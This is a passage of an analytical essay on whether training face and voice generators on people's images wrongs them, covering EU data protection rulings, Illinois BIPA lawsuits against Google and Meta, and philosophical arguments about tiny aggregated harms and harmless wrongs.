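In September 2025, the EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU agency that handles failing banks collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The court held that the comments remained personal data for the agency, which held the key to the codes, but might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote them.

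A developer that keeps its training photographs is in the agency's position, because it can compare a generated face with them. A shop that licenses the generator is more like Deloitte, but only up to a point, because a face is much easier to trace than comments with the names removed. The shop's staff can use a face search engine, and if the shop publishes the face in an advertisement, Anna's friends can recognize her.

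In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this idea to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organization that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient might be able to. The shop could then argue that its obligations don't depend on whether Anna's friends can identify her. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition because it would narrow people's protection. The current definition applies unless and until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the change.

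### A generator that leaks 3% of its subjects

Suppose a company trains a face generator on portraits of 100,000 people, and the generator leaks the identifying features of 3,000 of them, including Anna. Each of the 3,000 appears in one of every 100,000 generated faces, so 3% of the faces show a training subject. The company says the leak is too small to matter.

The average does not help the company under the Board's test, because the risk falls on particular people. Someone who generates a million faces can expect ten that show Anna. One graphics card can produce a million GAN faces in about a day, and anyone can download a face matcher, so these are means people are reasonably likely to use. At a false match rate of one in a million, about one match would be coincidental, so ten matches are good evidence that the model retains Anna's features, unless she belongs to a group whose faces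 the matcher confuses more often.

The company could also argue that a tester needs a photograph of Anna to find her among the generated faces, and so learns nothing new about her face. A stranger who has only the generated faces can't tell which 3% show real people. This is a better argument, but the GDPR protects information even if someone already has it. A match also reveals that Anna was in the training data, which could be sensitive if everyone in it had the same illness. A regulator who followed the Board's opinion probably wouldn't consider this generator anonymous.

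A low Scaled Overlap wouldn't be enough to support the company's claim, since the score can be low even when there are thousands of leaks. Differential privacy would be better evidence if its guarantee covered each person and were strong enough to give meaningful protection.

The answer is less clear for a partial likeness. The Board did not say how closely an output must resemble someone. A face that shares only Anna's mole and jaw reveals something about her if somebody can tell the features are hers, and the Board's test leaves the regulator to decide whether anyone can. A coincidental likeness does not count against the model, because the test concerns people whose data trained it.

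### What follows from unlawful training

If the generator is not anonymous and the company trained it unlawfully, the Board leaves it to regulators to decide case by case whether the company can keep using it. The Board expects another business that uses the generator to check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation, and to check more thoroughly if its own use is riskier.

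If the company trained the model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the Board thinks the GDPR would not apply to running it, so the earlier violation would not make its use unlawful. This matters for most of the other 97,000 people in the example. A regulator could punish the company for collecting their portraits. But if the company removed the leaks, none of the 100,000 could use the GDPR to object to what the generator does afterwards, even though it was trained on their portraits.

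### What BIPA protects

Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, BIPA, covers less than the GDPR but is easier for individuals to enforce. A private company must give written notice and get written permission before it collects a biometric identifier. The law defines these identifiers as fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of the shape of a face or hand. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, as Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains.

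Photographs are not biometric identifiers under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), so copying Anna's portrait into a training set does not by itself violate the law, but using software to take measurements from the portrait may. *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview* (Cahoy, 2022) reports that the judge in a case against Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, refused to exempt face data just because it came from photographs.

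Whether training takes such measurements depends on the generator. Some face generators learn to draw a face from its embedding, so a face recognition system has to compute an embedding for each training picture. Google's TacoSpawn learns a separate list of numbers for each training speaker. These lists look a lot like faceprints and voiceprints. A plain diffusion model produces no such lists. Training adjusts one shared set of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones belong to Anna.

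### The musicians against Google

In *Kogon v. Google*, lesser-known musicians allege that Google extracted their voiceprints while training its music generator, Lyria. Lyria can sing in realistic male and female voices, including baritone and soprano. The musicians argue that Google could not have built this ability without computing representations of human voices, and that these representations are voiceprints.

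On June 8, 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its lawyers call the voiceprint theory speculation and say the musicians' own account of the training contradicts it. In that account, Google first removes the artists' names, turns the recordings into compact codes called tokens, trains a model to predict sequences of tokens, and then teaches it to connect combinations of tokens with general descriptions, such as a folk song with a male voice in an emotional mood. The lawyers argue that none of these steps isolates one singer's voice.

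They also point to Magenta RealTime, a related Google model that anyone can download. The musicians have not found a voiceprint in its 800 million parameters or a recognizable singer in its output.

That is weak evidence that no voiceprints exist. A company could compute them during development and leave them out of the released model, and nobody can find a voice by reading 800 million numbers. Cai and colleagues showed that a speech generator can retain detectable traces of its training speakers, although the generators they tested had been fine-tuned on fewer than 50 people. But the musicians have to describe facts that make their claim plausible, and arguing that the company must have computed voiceprints may not be enough. In 2024 the same judge dismissed a similar claim against X. The plaintiff had argued that computing a code from a photograph required scanning the face in it, and the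 judge responded that the code might represent the whole picture.

Google's lawyers add that even if the company had extracted voice data, the musicians have not shown that it could identify them. They rely on *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a federal appeals decision about Facebook from the Ninth Circuit.

### Could the data identify someone?

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. A feature called Tag Suggestions cropped each face and turned it into a list of numbers, which Facebook called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends, then deleted the signature after a fraction of a second.

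The trial judge had ruled that Facebook could not be expected to ask permission from total strangers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because BIPA protects any "person", not just customers. This part of the decision helps people whose pictures a developer collected from the web, since few of them have any relationship with the developer.

Zellmer still lost. The judges held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, even if it appears on the law's list. Meta presented evidence that face signatures could not identify people who did not use Facebook. Zellmer replied that the signatures could predict age and gender, but those traits don't single anyone out, and Facebook's software had once matched him with a woman.

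A face signature is a kind of face embedding, and matchers identify people by comparing embeddings. Facebook could not identify Zellmer, mainly because it had no template of his face to compare with the signature. The judges also accepted that nobody could recover information about a person from a face signature. Arc2Face draws recognizable faces from embeddings, so this is not true of embeddings in general, though it may be true of Facebook's system. The Ninth Circuit limited its conclusion to the evidence in the case, so the result could differ for a company that stores embeddings beside names.

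*Delgado v. Meta* shows how the evidence can change the outcome. Natalie Delgado, who has a Facebook account, dictated messages, sent voice recordings and made calls through Messenger. Meta argued that it had never used her recordings to identify her. Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, refused to rule for Meta without a trial because "BIPA applies if it could", as quoted by Barnes & Thornburg. Delgado had presented evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that calculate probable matches. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only if a person has formally registered a voice sample, but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

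Illston had laid the groundwork for this in January 2025, when she ordered Meta to disclose what its technology was capable of, not just what it had set up for the recordings of Illinois users, in the Northern District of California's *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. She issued her decision on the evidence in May 2026 and unsealed it in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that Meta asked to appeal immediately the following month, and that Illston refused because she considered the legal standard already settled by *Zellmer*.

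The two decisions apply the same test to different facts, so Google's reliance on *Zellmer* leaves open in *Kogon* whether "could identify" refers only to Lyria's tokens or to everything Google can do. If it refers only to the tokens, the musicians must show that a string of tokens can identify a particular singer. If it refers to everything Google can do, removing the artists' names helps Google much less, because Google also runs YouTube, where the same recordings appear under those names. *Delgado* favours the broader reading, but Delgado's recordings came from her own account, which links voice to person much more directly than a training set does.

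A state court case about Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could help people in training data more. Siri's speech recognition converts what people say into lists of numbers, called feature vectors, to work out the words. The court allowed customers to sue as a group on the theory that these vectors could also identify the speaker, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers* (2026). If the theory succeeds, a company could count as collecting voiceprints even if it has no interest in who is speaking, as is true of most developers of generative models. But the court did not decide whether the customers were right.

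### The 2026 lawsuits over training

In May 2026 seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google over the voices in products such as Gemini Live and NotebookLM. Their complaint, Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Alphabet, Inc* (2026), addresses the weak point in *Kogon* by citing Google's own research, including a paper that describes audio tokens that capture "speaker characteristics". The lawyers argue that training a model to predict such tokens embeds each speaker's voiceprint in the model's parameters, so that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing".

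The research supports the first half of this argument, since a model could not reproduce a voice if its tokens carried no information about it. The lawyers only infer the second half. A model can learn from thousands of speakers how voices vary without keeping enough about any one speaker to identify her. The seven plaintiffs would need a test like that of Cai and colleagues to show that Google's models kept enough to identify them. The lawyers also only infer that Google used the same method in its commercial products.

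The lawyers also note that Google already requires customers who want a custom voice to supply a recording in which the speaker agrees to the copying. This shows that Google can ask for consent and recognizes a need for it when it copies a particular person. It is less persuasive as evidence about a general model, which is not meant to imitate any particular speaker.

The same firm filed a parallel suit against Meta a day later. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) lists Meta's earlier settlements, including $68.5 million over Instagram in Illinois and $1.4 billion with the state of Texas. Google settled with Texas for $1.375 billion. These sums explain why lawyers keep bringing biometric claims, but the settled cases concerned other features, so they don't show that training extracts an identifier.

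In a third case, residents of Illinois and California sued Meta on September 4, 2026, over photographs on Facebook and Instagram. They allege that Meta took biometric information from users' photographs for a face recognition system (Kimery, 2026, *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*). According to their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), the system, called NameTag, could turn a face seen through Meta's smart glasses into a faceprint and compare it with stored ones. The lawyers also claim that training Meta's image generators, Emu and Muse Image, created and stored biometric information about the people in the pictures.

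The NameTag claim fits BIPA much better, because a system that names people has to be able to identify them. Winning that claim would not prove that an image generator stores faceprints. The lawyers want to represent everyone in the United States whose picture someone uploaded to Facebook or Instagram since September 2021, a group that probably includes many people whose photographs trained neither system.

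Meta is relying on that gap in its defense. In November it asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss a proposed class action, almost certainly this one, over the use of Facebook and Instagram photographs to train AI. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their specific photos, and that it is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA does exempt financial institutions covered by a federal banking privacy law, but it would be surprising if a small subsidiary could exempt the whole company.

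The argument about specific photos is more serious. Only Meta knows which pictures it used, and it would have to reveal this only if the case went ahead. People outside the company could try the methods that Webster and colleagues or Cai and colleagues developed, but these work best when a model has trained on few people. If a platform trains on most public posts, a user can reasonably infer that hers were included, but someone whose picture appeared once in a friend's album can't infer that the picture was used.

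### Does a claimant have to show harm?

In Illinois state courts, a person can sue over a violation of BIPA without showing any further injury. The Illinois Supreme Court held this in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), after an amusement park took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice and permission, and his mother sued on his behalf. By the same rule, Anna would not have to show that anyone recognized her in a generated face.

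The 2026 suits against Google and Meta are in federal court, where plaintiffs must show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The US Supreme Court let those 1,853 people claim damages for the false flags, but not the other 6,332, whose files had never left the company.

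A training subject whose features are in a model but never appear in its output seems to resemble the 6,332 class members in *TransUnion*. BIPA cases have gone differently because courts have treated the taking of the identifier as the injury. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that creating a face template without consent was the harm the law was meant to prevent. *Patel* predates *TransUnion*, but the same court relied on it in *Zellmer* in 2024. Zellmer lacked a concrete injury only because face signatures did not count as identifiers. In *Kogon*, Google's lawyers argue that the musicians suffered no injury that would support certain copyright-related claims, since the musicians identify no infringing song, but the lawyers don't make that argument about voiceprints. For a training subject, then, proving harm under BIPA mostly means proving that the company extracted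 an identifier.

A person can also sue in an Illinois court, although companies can often move large cases to federal court. Cities 92.9, a local radio station, reported on one such suit, filed in St. Clair County over Messenger's face filters.

The GDPR falls between the two American rules. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's highest court held that people are entitled to compensation for a violation only if it caused them damage. Distress can count as damage, and it need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Regulators can act without proof of damage.

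### Money, erasure and deleted models

Under BIPA, a company that negligently extracted faceprints from 5 million Illinois residents could owe $1,000 to each, or $5 billion in total. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. This reduces liability more for employers who scan workers' fingers every day than for a company that trained one model.

Fines do not remove anyone from a model, but European regulators can also restrict processing temporarily and order a company to erase data it processed unlawfully, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. Under the Board's opinion, if part of the data cannot be erased, a regulator may order the company to delete the whole training set or the model, provided this is proportionate.

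Anna can also ask the company to erase her data. Deleting her portrait from the training set is easy if the company can find it. If her pictures have no names attached, she may have to supply a photograph so that face recognition software can find them, which gives the company a new faceprint.

Deleting the portrait leaves the trained model unchanged. Retraining without her pictures would remove their influence, but for a large generator this could cost millions of dollars per request. Machine unlearning is meant to do the same more cheaply by adjusting the trained model until it behaves as if it had never trained on her pictures. An unlearning method can suppress the outputs developers test for but miss others. The Stable Diffusion repairs that Di and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, since the model still copied foregrounds.

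Even a face generator fully retrained without Anna's data might still draw faces that look like her, especially if her features are common. Similarly, when Jayaraman and Evans removed patients' records and retrained their model, most of those patients remained exposed because the model could still infer their traits from other patients' records. Faces drawn by the retrained generator would no longer be identity leakage, and erasing Anna's data could not prevent them.

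Everalbum, a photo storage company, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures. Similarly, the plaintiffs in *Marin* want a court to make Google destroy or retrain its voice models.

Such an order is easier to justify for a face recognition system built from the data of one company's customers than for a general model that millions of people use and in which seven plaintiffs' data was a tiny part of the training data. It also covers only the copies that the company controls, so anyone who has already downloaded an open model such as Stable Diffusion can keep using it.

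## Is it a harm to contribute an unnoticeable part of a model?

Most training subjects will never come across a generated face that a friend could mistake for theirs. In the example of the generator that leaks 3,000 of its 100,000 subjects, the other 97,000 only helped teach it what faces look like. Each made a diffuse contribution, a very small part of what the model can do.

The best argument that this did not harm them uses the counterfactual account of harm, under which an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a chapter on the duty not to harm others, defends a version of this account.

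Suppose a company trains a face generator on 70,000 portraits, including Anna's, and no output looks like her. To tell whether this harmed her, we can compare her life with what it would have been if the company had left her portrait out. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that generators trained on different large sets of portraits can draw nearly the same faces, so losing one portrait would change almost nothing. Customers would buy the same product, and Anna would have the same job, friends and savings. The company therefore did not harm her, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other 69,999 people.

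An opponent can object that this argument treats effects nobody notices as no effects, or that it considers removing only one person at a time while everyone else stays in the training data.

### A thousand torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) challenged the idea that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects if they are too small for anyone to notice. He imagined a thousand torturers who each have one victim and turn a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In a second version, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

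Parfit thought each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as before. One explanation is that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice. On this view, each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people, which comes to as much as he used to inflict on one. Another explanation is that each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, even if he himself harms nobody. Parfit believed in unnoticeable harms but preferred to rely on the second explanation, because fewer people would dispute it.

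In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan tried to do without both ideas, arguing that in many such cases a single act has a small chance of causing a large harm. If a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25, someone who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that makes 25 more chickens suffer. The expected harm is 25 × 1/25, or one chicken's suffering.

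In Kagan's thought experiment, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine that tortures a single victim. With every switch off, the victim says he is in no pain. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would have to give the same answer after every switch, including the thousandth, when he is in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference that he can feel.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that some changes have no exact trigger. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post, quotes her example of a village that overfishes its waters. There may be no single fish whose removal leaves the population unable to replenish itself. The post answers that only our description of the population as "healthy" is vague, and that removing each fish near the boundary makes the population's prospects slightly worse. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague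 difference*, judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is wrong.

Even if Kagan is right, his argument does little to show that Anna is harmed. The torture victim feels it when a switch makes a noticeable difference. Anna's portrait would have some chance of making a noticeable difference to the company's generator, but a slightly more realistic eyelid on an invented face does nothing to her.

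### One company, many people

In the torturers' case, many people each do a little to someone who undoubtedly suffers, and it is hard to explain why any one of them is to blame. One company used all 70,000 portraits to build the face generator. It can't say that its part was too small to matter, because the generator wouldn't exist without it. But it is unclear whether any of the 70,000 people suffered.

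The torturers are a better match for the company's customers. If thousands of people pay ten dollars a month for a generator that puts an actor out of work, each can say that the actor would have lost the work even if they hadn't subscribed. The torturers are also a fair match for companies that all train on the same actor's portraits, each slightly increasing the number of faces like hers in circulation.

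Another of Parfit's cases, the Single Torturer, is closer to the company's situation. One morning only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as 500 turns of the switch would cause. He turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims, and nobody feels a difference. Parfit was inclined to think that he acts wrongly but knew many people who disagreed. The torturer acts alone, as the company does, so what a group does together can't explain why his act would be wrong. If it is wrong because of its effects, those effects must be too small to notice and add up across many people.

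### A cent from a million accounts

Theft is a clearer case of a small loss to many people. Suppose a programmer secretly takes one cent from each of a million bank accounts and ends up with $10,000. Each account holder is a cent worse off than they would have been, so on the counterfactual view of harm, the programmer has slightly harmed a million people.

Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) describe an example by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of 100 beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate, so each bandit leaves with 100 beans and the villagers have no lunch left. Glover counts each missing bean as a hundredth of a lunch, which makes each bandit responsible for one lunch. By the same arithmetic, a bandit who came alone and took one bean from every plate would also have taken one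 lunch, although every villager would still have 99 beans.

It is less obvious that a hundred people missing one bean each is as bad as one person missing lunch. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), another blog post, quotes an argument by Parfit against ignoring small amounts. Suppose we can give either one person an extra year of life or a million others an extra minute each. The year seems more important, but it is only about half a million minutes. If just over a million people each took a turn as the one person, always choosing the year would give everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes would give everyone about two.

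A commenter objected that this shows only that making the choice a million times is wrong, just as taking fifty doses of a painkiller in a row would be wrong even though a single dose is fine. The post's author replied that painkiller doses affect each other, whereas preventing one person's year of pain is worth the same whatever happens to anyone else. This is a good reply as far as the value of the outcomes goes. The commenter accepted that the effects are independent, but thought that someone could still hold that the number of repetitions affects which choices are right.

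T. M. Scanlon has defended the view, as Parfit (2017) describes it in *Responses*, that people cannot reject a moral principle by pointing to how many it would burden. On this view, a company that cost 70,000 people a cent each would face 70,000 one-cent complaints, not a single complaint about $700. An engineer who would lose her job if a court ordered the company to delete the generator would have a stronger complaint than any of those people. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) reports that Scanlon later called his treatment of this problem the least satisfactory part of his book.

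Small losses also add up for one person when many companies impose them. If 10,000 companies each took a cent from Anna, she would lose $100. Parfit makes the same point about commuting. Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand others by two seconds each, 33 minutes in total. If most commuters drive, these delays make everyone late every day, even though most people would consider two seconds trivial.

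These arguments make it hard to dismiss a loss just because it is small. But they are hard to apply to training, because a thief takes a cent from each account, whereas Anna still has her portrait after a company copies it. If neither she nor anyone else loses anything, the total loss across 70,000 people is still zero.

### Equal shares of a $7 million model

Suppose the generator is worth $7 million. Divided equally among the 70,000 training subjects, that is $100 each, which looks like a measure of what the company took from Anna. Estimating that amount by removing people from the training data gives different answers.

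The calculation uses an invented rule in which the generator's value rises by about $435,000 each time the number of portraits doubles, so early portraits add more than later ones. Under this rule, the company has a strong reason to collect portraits but almost no reason to care about any one of them.

| Portraits removed | Value the company loses | Equal shares of those removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's | $9 | $100 |
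| Half of them | $435,000 | $3.5 million |
| All 70,000 | $7 million | $7 million |

Seventy thousand separate losses of $9 total about $630,000, less than a tenth of what the company loses if everyone leaves at once. So even if each person's portrait is worth little on its own, the portraits may be worth a lot together.

The equal share matches the loss only when everyone leaves. Parfit shows why it is unreliable for one person with an example in which 100 trapped miners can be rescued only if four people stand on a lift. If a fifth person joins, an equal share credits each rescuer with 20 lives, although the fifth made no difference and could have saved ten other people elsewhere. If only four people are available, an equal share credits each with 25 lives, although all 100 miners would die if any one of the four left. Kagan rejects such shares because they do not show what any individual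 act changed. Equal shares might still be a fair way to divide a payment, but they don't measure how much Anna's portrait contributed.

All these figures also measure the company's gains rather than Anna's losses. Her loss depends on what the company would have done instead. If it would have left her out, she lost nothing. If it would have asked permission and paid $2 per portrait, she lost $2. It is unlikely to have paid $100 per portrait, because that would have used up the generator's whole value. If it would have photographed a few dozen models who signed releases, as Icons8 did, the models might have earned a fee and Anna would have earned nothing, so the people worse off are models who never appeared in the training data.

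The company and Anna's lawyer could each compare what happened with whichever alternative suits them. Norcross argues in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that the context of a conversation helps settle which alternative is relevant to whether someone was harmed. That would explain why both sides can sound right, but it wouldn't settle how much a court should award. The company has the stronger case if the comparison is with what it would actually have done, because finding 70,000 strangers and paying them $2 each would probably cost more than hiring models.

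### A small chance of a serious loss

So far Anna's portrait has had no effect on her life. But the company could not have known this in advance, since a generator may reproduce someone's features in the villain of a drama series. Suppose that being in the training data adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss worth $50,000. Each person's expected loss is then $5. Among 70,000 people, we would expect about seven to suffer the full loss, for a total of $350,000.

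*Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) calls treating a tiny chance as no chance "rounding to zero." Parfit made the same point with an example about nuclear engineers. If they ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk of a part failing, and there were many reactors with many such parts, a catastrophe would soon follow. Similarly, the company exposes so many people that it should expect some to suffer the loss, even though it can't tell which ones.

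This is a good reason for the company to take care, but it doesn't show that the company harmed the people who were lucky. Someone could argue that it did because the risk made their prospects worse, just as a lottery ticket improves its holder's prospects before the draw. Escaping the risk would be worth about $5 to Anna.

The best reply is that this counts the same harm twice. The seven unlucky people lose $350,000 between them. If the risk were a further harm of $5 to each of the 70,000, the total would be $700,000, although nothing else had gone wrong. Once the company retires the generator, the other 69,993 people are as well off as they would have been without it, apart from any losses the risk caused. Anna might pay for a service that searches the web for her face, or stop posting portraits that bring her work. Those are ordinary losses on the counterfactual account. The risk alone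 is better understood as a reason to blame the company for carelessness than as a harm to everyone exposed to it.

The added risk must also come from using Anna's portrait, because a generator trained without it could still draw a face like hers by chance, as Grok apparently did with the gun shop owner Steven Grove. With a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1 per person, including her portrait could raise the chance of such a loss by at most about a tenth of what it would be without the portrait. Nobody has measured the real chance for ordinary generators, and it is probably much higher for people with many photographs in the data.

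Kagan accepts that better information can change the calculation. If a customer knew that the butcher ordered more chickens after every 25th sale and that exactly 66 other chickens would sell that day, buying one more would do no expected harm. A company that checked its generated faces against every training subject would similarly learn that the risk was small for most people and large for a few. It could then protect those few, for example by retraining without their portraits.

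### Losing work to the model

People can also lose a lot when a model's output doesn't resemble them. Suppose a company trains a music generator on recordings by 1,000 session singers. Its customers stop hiring singers, and the 1,000 lose $5 million a year between them, or $5,000 each. Leaving out any one singer's recordings would not have reduced anyone's loss, including hers, but leaving out all 1,000 would have prevented the losses because the generator could not have sung.

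If we remove one singer at a time, the company appears to have harmed nobody, although each singer is $5,000 poorer. That comparison is wrong because the company made one decision, to build a generator from all 1,000 singers' recordings. If it would otherwise have built nothing, that decision left every singer worse off. The counterfactual account then finds a serious harm without relying on unnoticeable ones. This reasoning also covers people whom the claims by Jason Isbell's group against Suno might not help, such as a singer whose voice no output evokes.

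But a singer whose recordings the company never used may lose $5,000 too. The harm comes from competing with the generator, so it falls on singers in general, not on training subjects in particular. Competition also costs people money all the time. A bakery loses customers when a cheaper one opens across the street, and few people think the new baker owes it compensation.

The singers can answer that the new baker did not use the old one's recipes without asking. That is a fair distinction, but it concerns how the company became able to compete, not how much the singers lost, so it would apply equally to a singer who lost no work.

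The company might also reply that a competitor would have built the same generator. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this pre-emption and gives the example of a chemist who considers a job in weapons research that someone else will do if the chemist refuses. Kagan's reasoning about small chances doesn't apply, because refusing has no chance of preventing the research. Venkatesh finds the same problem in the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose business to a harsher rival. A music company that paid singers might similarly lose business to one that didn't.

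Parfit argues that in such cases people can act wrongly by belonging to a group that together does harm. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither made a difference, but both acted wrongly. Nefsky objects in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that this does not explain why someone whose act changes nothing belongs to the group. She says Parfit later admitted that his rules for membership left out the acts he wanted to include. Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference by itself. On that view, a company whose generator takes bookings from the singers helps to bring about their loss, even if a rival was ready to do the same.

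As a defence, pre-emption also excuses too much. If it worked, a pickpocket on a street full of pickpockets would harm nobody, because someone else would have taken the wallet. Few people would accept that, which is a reason to doubt the simple counterfactual account.

The company would do better to argue that a generator trained only on recordings that singers had agreed to license would have taken the same bookings. Suno says it built its v6 model from licensed music alone, so this is at least possible. Each singer would then have lost $5,000 either way, and the only harm from using their recordings without permission would be the licensing fee that some of them missed.

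## Can people be wronged when no one can recognize them?

A person can have a complaint about something that left her no worse off. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into your home while you are out and taking a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets and leaves no trace. You never find out, and on the counterfactual account of harm he has not harmed you. Most people would still say he wronged you, because it is up to you who sleeps in your bed.

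Ripstein uses such cases to argue against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with one based on each person's independence.

Joel Feinberg's *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988) is mostly about acts that some people condemn although nobody in particular has a grievance. Feinberg thought the state should hardly ever punish these. But you have a grievance against the napper even if you never learn of it, and if training wrongs anyone, it also wrongs particular people.

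A company that trains a face generator on Anna's portrait seems to do much the same as the napper. It uses something of hers without asking, leaves it where it was and changes nothing in her life. But while you may clearly keep strangers out of your bed, it is less clear that Anna may stop a company from learning from a portrait that anyone can look at. An architect who studies your house from the pavement is not trespassing. To show that the company wronged Anna, someone has to explain why it needed her permission.

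### Control over one's image

One answer is that people have authority over what others do with their image. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) defends this view with a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman. Someone makes a pornographic deepfake from a woman's public photographs, and neither she nor anyone else can ever find out that it exists. Kirkpatrick argues that this wrongs her even though it does not affect her welfare.

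Kirkpatrick compares making a deepfake of someone to forging a cheque. Suppose you owe a man £50, and before you can pay, he steals your chequebook, forges your signature and pays himself exactly £50. He gets only what you owed him, but he has still wronged you, because the payment was yours to authorize. Kirkpatrick thinks a deepfake likewise wrongs a person even if it is accurate or carries a disclaimer. He thinks it would still be wrong if software picked the victim at random and the maker never knew who she was.

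Parts of this argument seem to cover training. Kirkpatrick says people should decide whether their faces and voices become raw material for synthetic performances, and 70,000 training portraits are raw material in the ordinary sense. But his reason is narrower. He thinks each of us has an interest in being the only source of the actions others attribute to us. If a generated face resembles nobody, viewers won't attribute its actions to Anna.

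Kirkpatrick also denies that people have a right against mere resemblance. On his view, you may show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph or paint a celebrity from a picture, because the painter interprets the person instead of simulating her. A generator that blends thousands of faces neither interprets nor simulates Anna, so his reasons support a right against deepfakes much better than a right against training. He concedes that some people do not share his intuition about the secret deepfake, and probably fewer people would share it about a blended face.

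### Why the portrait was shared

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity fits training better. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Those norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue that privacy rules should consider the people involved and their purposes as well as the type of data.

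On this view, a breach happens when information reaches a recipient or serves a purpose that the norms rule out, whether or not anyone can recognize the person afterwards. So the fact that a portrait was public doesn't settle whether a company may use it. Anna may have posted hers for friends, and perhaps strangers, to look at, not for a company to use in building a product. A patient who has her knee scanned expects doctors to use the scan. Training a model to diagnose other patients' knees is easier to defend than making stock pictures from the scan, because it at least serves a medical purpose.

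The theory depends on what the norms are. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed people on whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the explicit consent of the copyright holders, and 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners were opposed. This is good evidence that people do not accept such training as normal, but it only partly supports Anna's case because the question was about copyright holders. The copyright in a portrait usually belongs to the photographer, who may have agreed to reuse when the person in the picture did not. The Flickr photographs in FFHQ, for example, carried licences that permitted some reuse, but many of the people in them had probably never seen those licences.

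Norms can also change. If companies collect portraits for long enough, people may come to expect it, and the theory would then seem to permit it. Nissenbaum answers that we can criticize a norm by asking whether it serves the purposes and values of its setting. Without this test, companies could make a practice acceptable by ignoring objections to it. But the disagreement then shifts to the purpose of posting a picture online, which people do for many reasons.

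### Gain without loss

People in the training data might also complain that the company profits from their contributions and gives them nothing. Isbell's group makes this point in the *Class Action Complaint*, which says that Suno projects $1 billion in revenue by 2028 and that the musicians will get none of it unless a court steps in. The complaint contrasts Suno with Udio, a competitor that has signed licensing deals and plans to pay artists who opt in.

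It can be wrong to gain from someone even if they lose nothing. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator*, a Kentucky case from 1936, a man ran tours through a cave that extended under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no entrance to the cave and had lost nothing, but the court awarded him a share of the profits.

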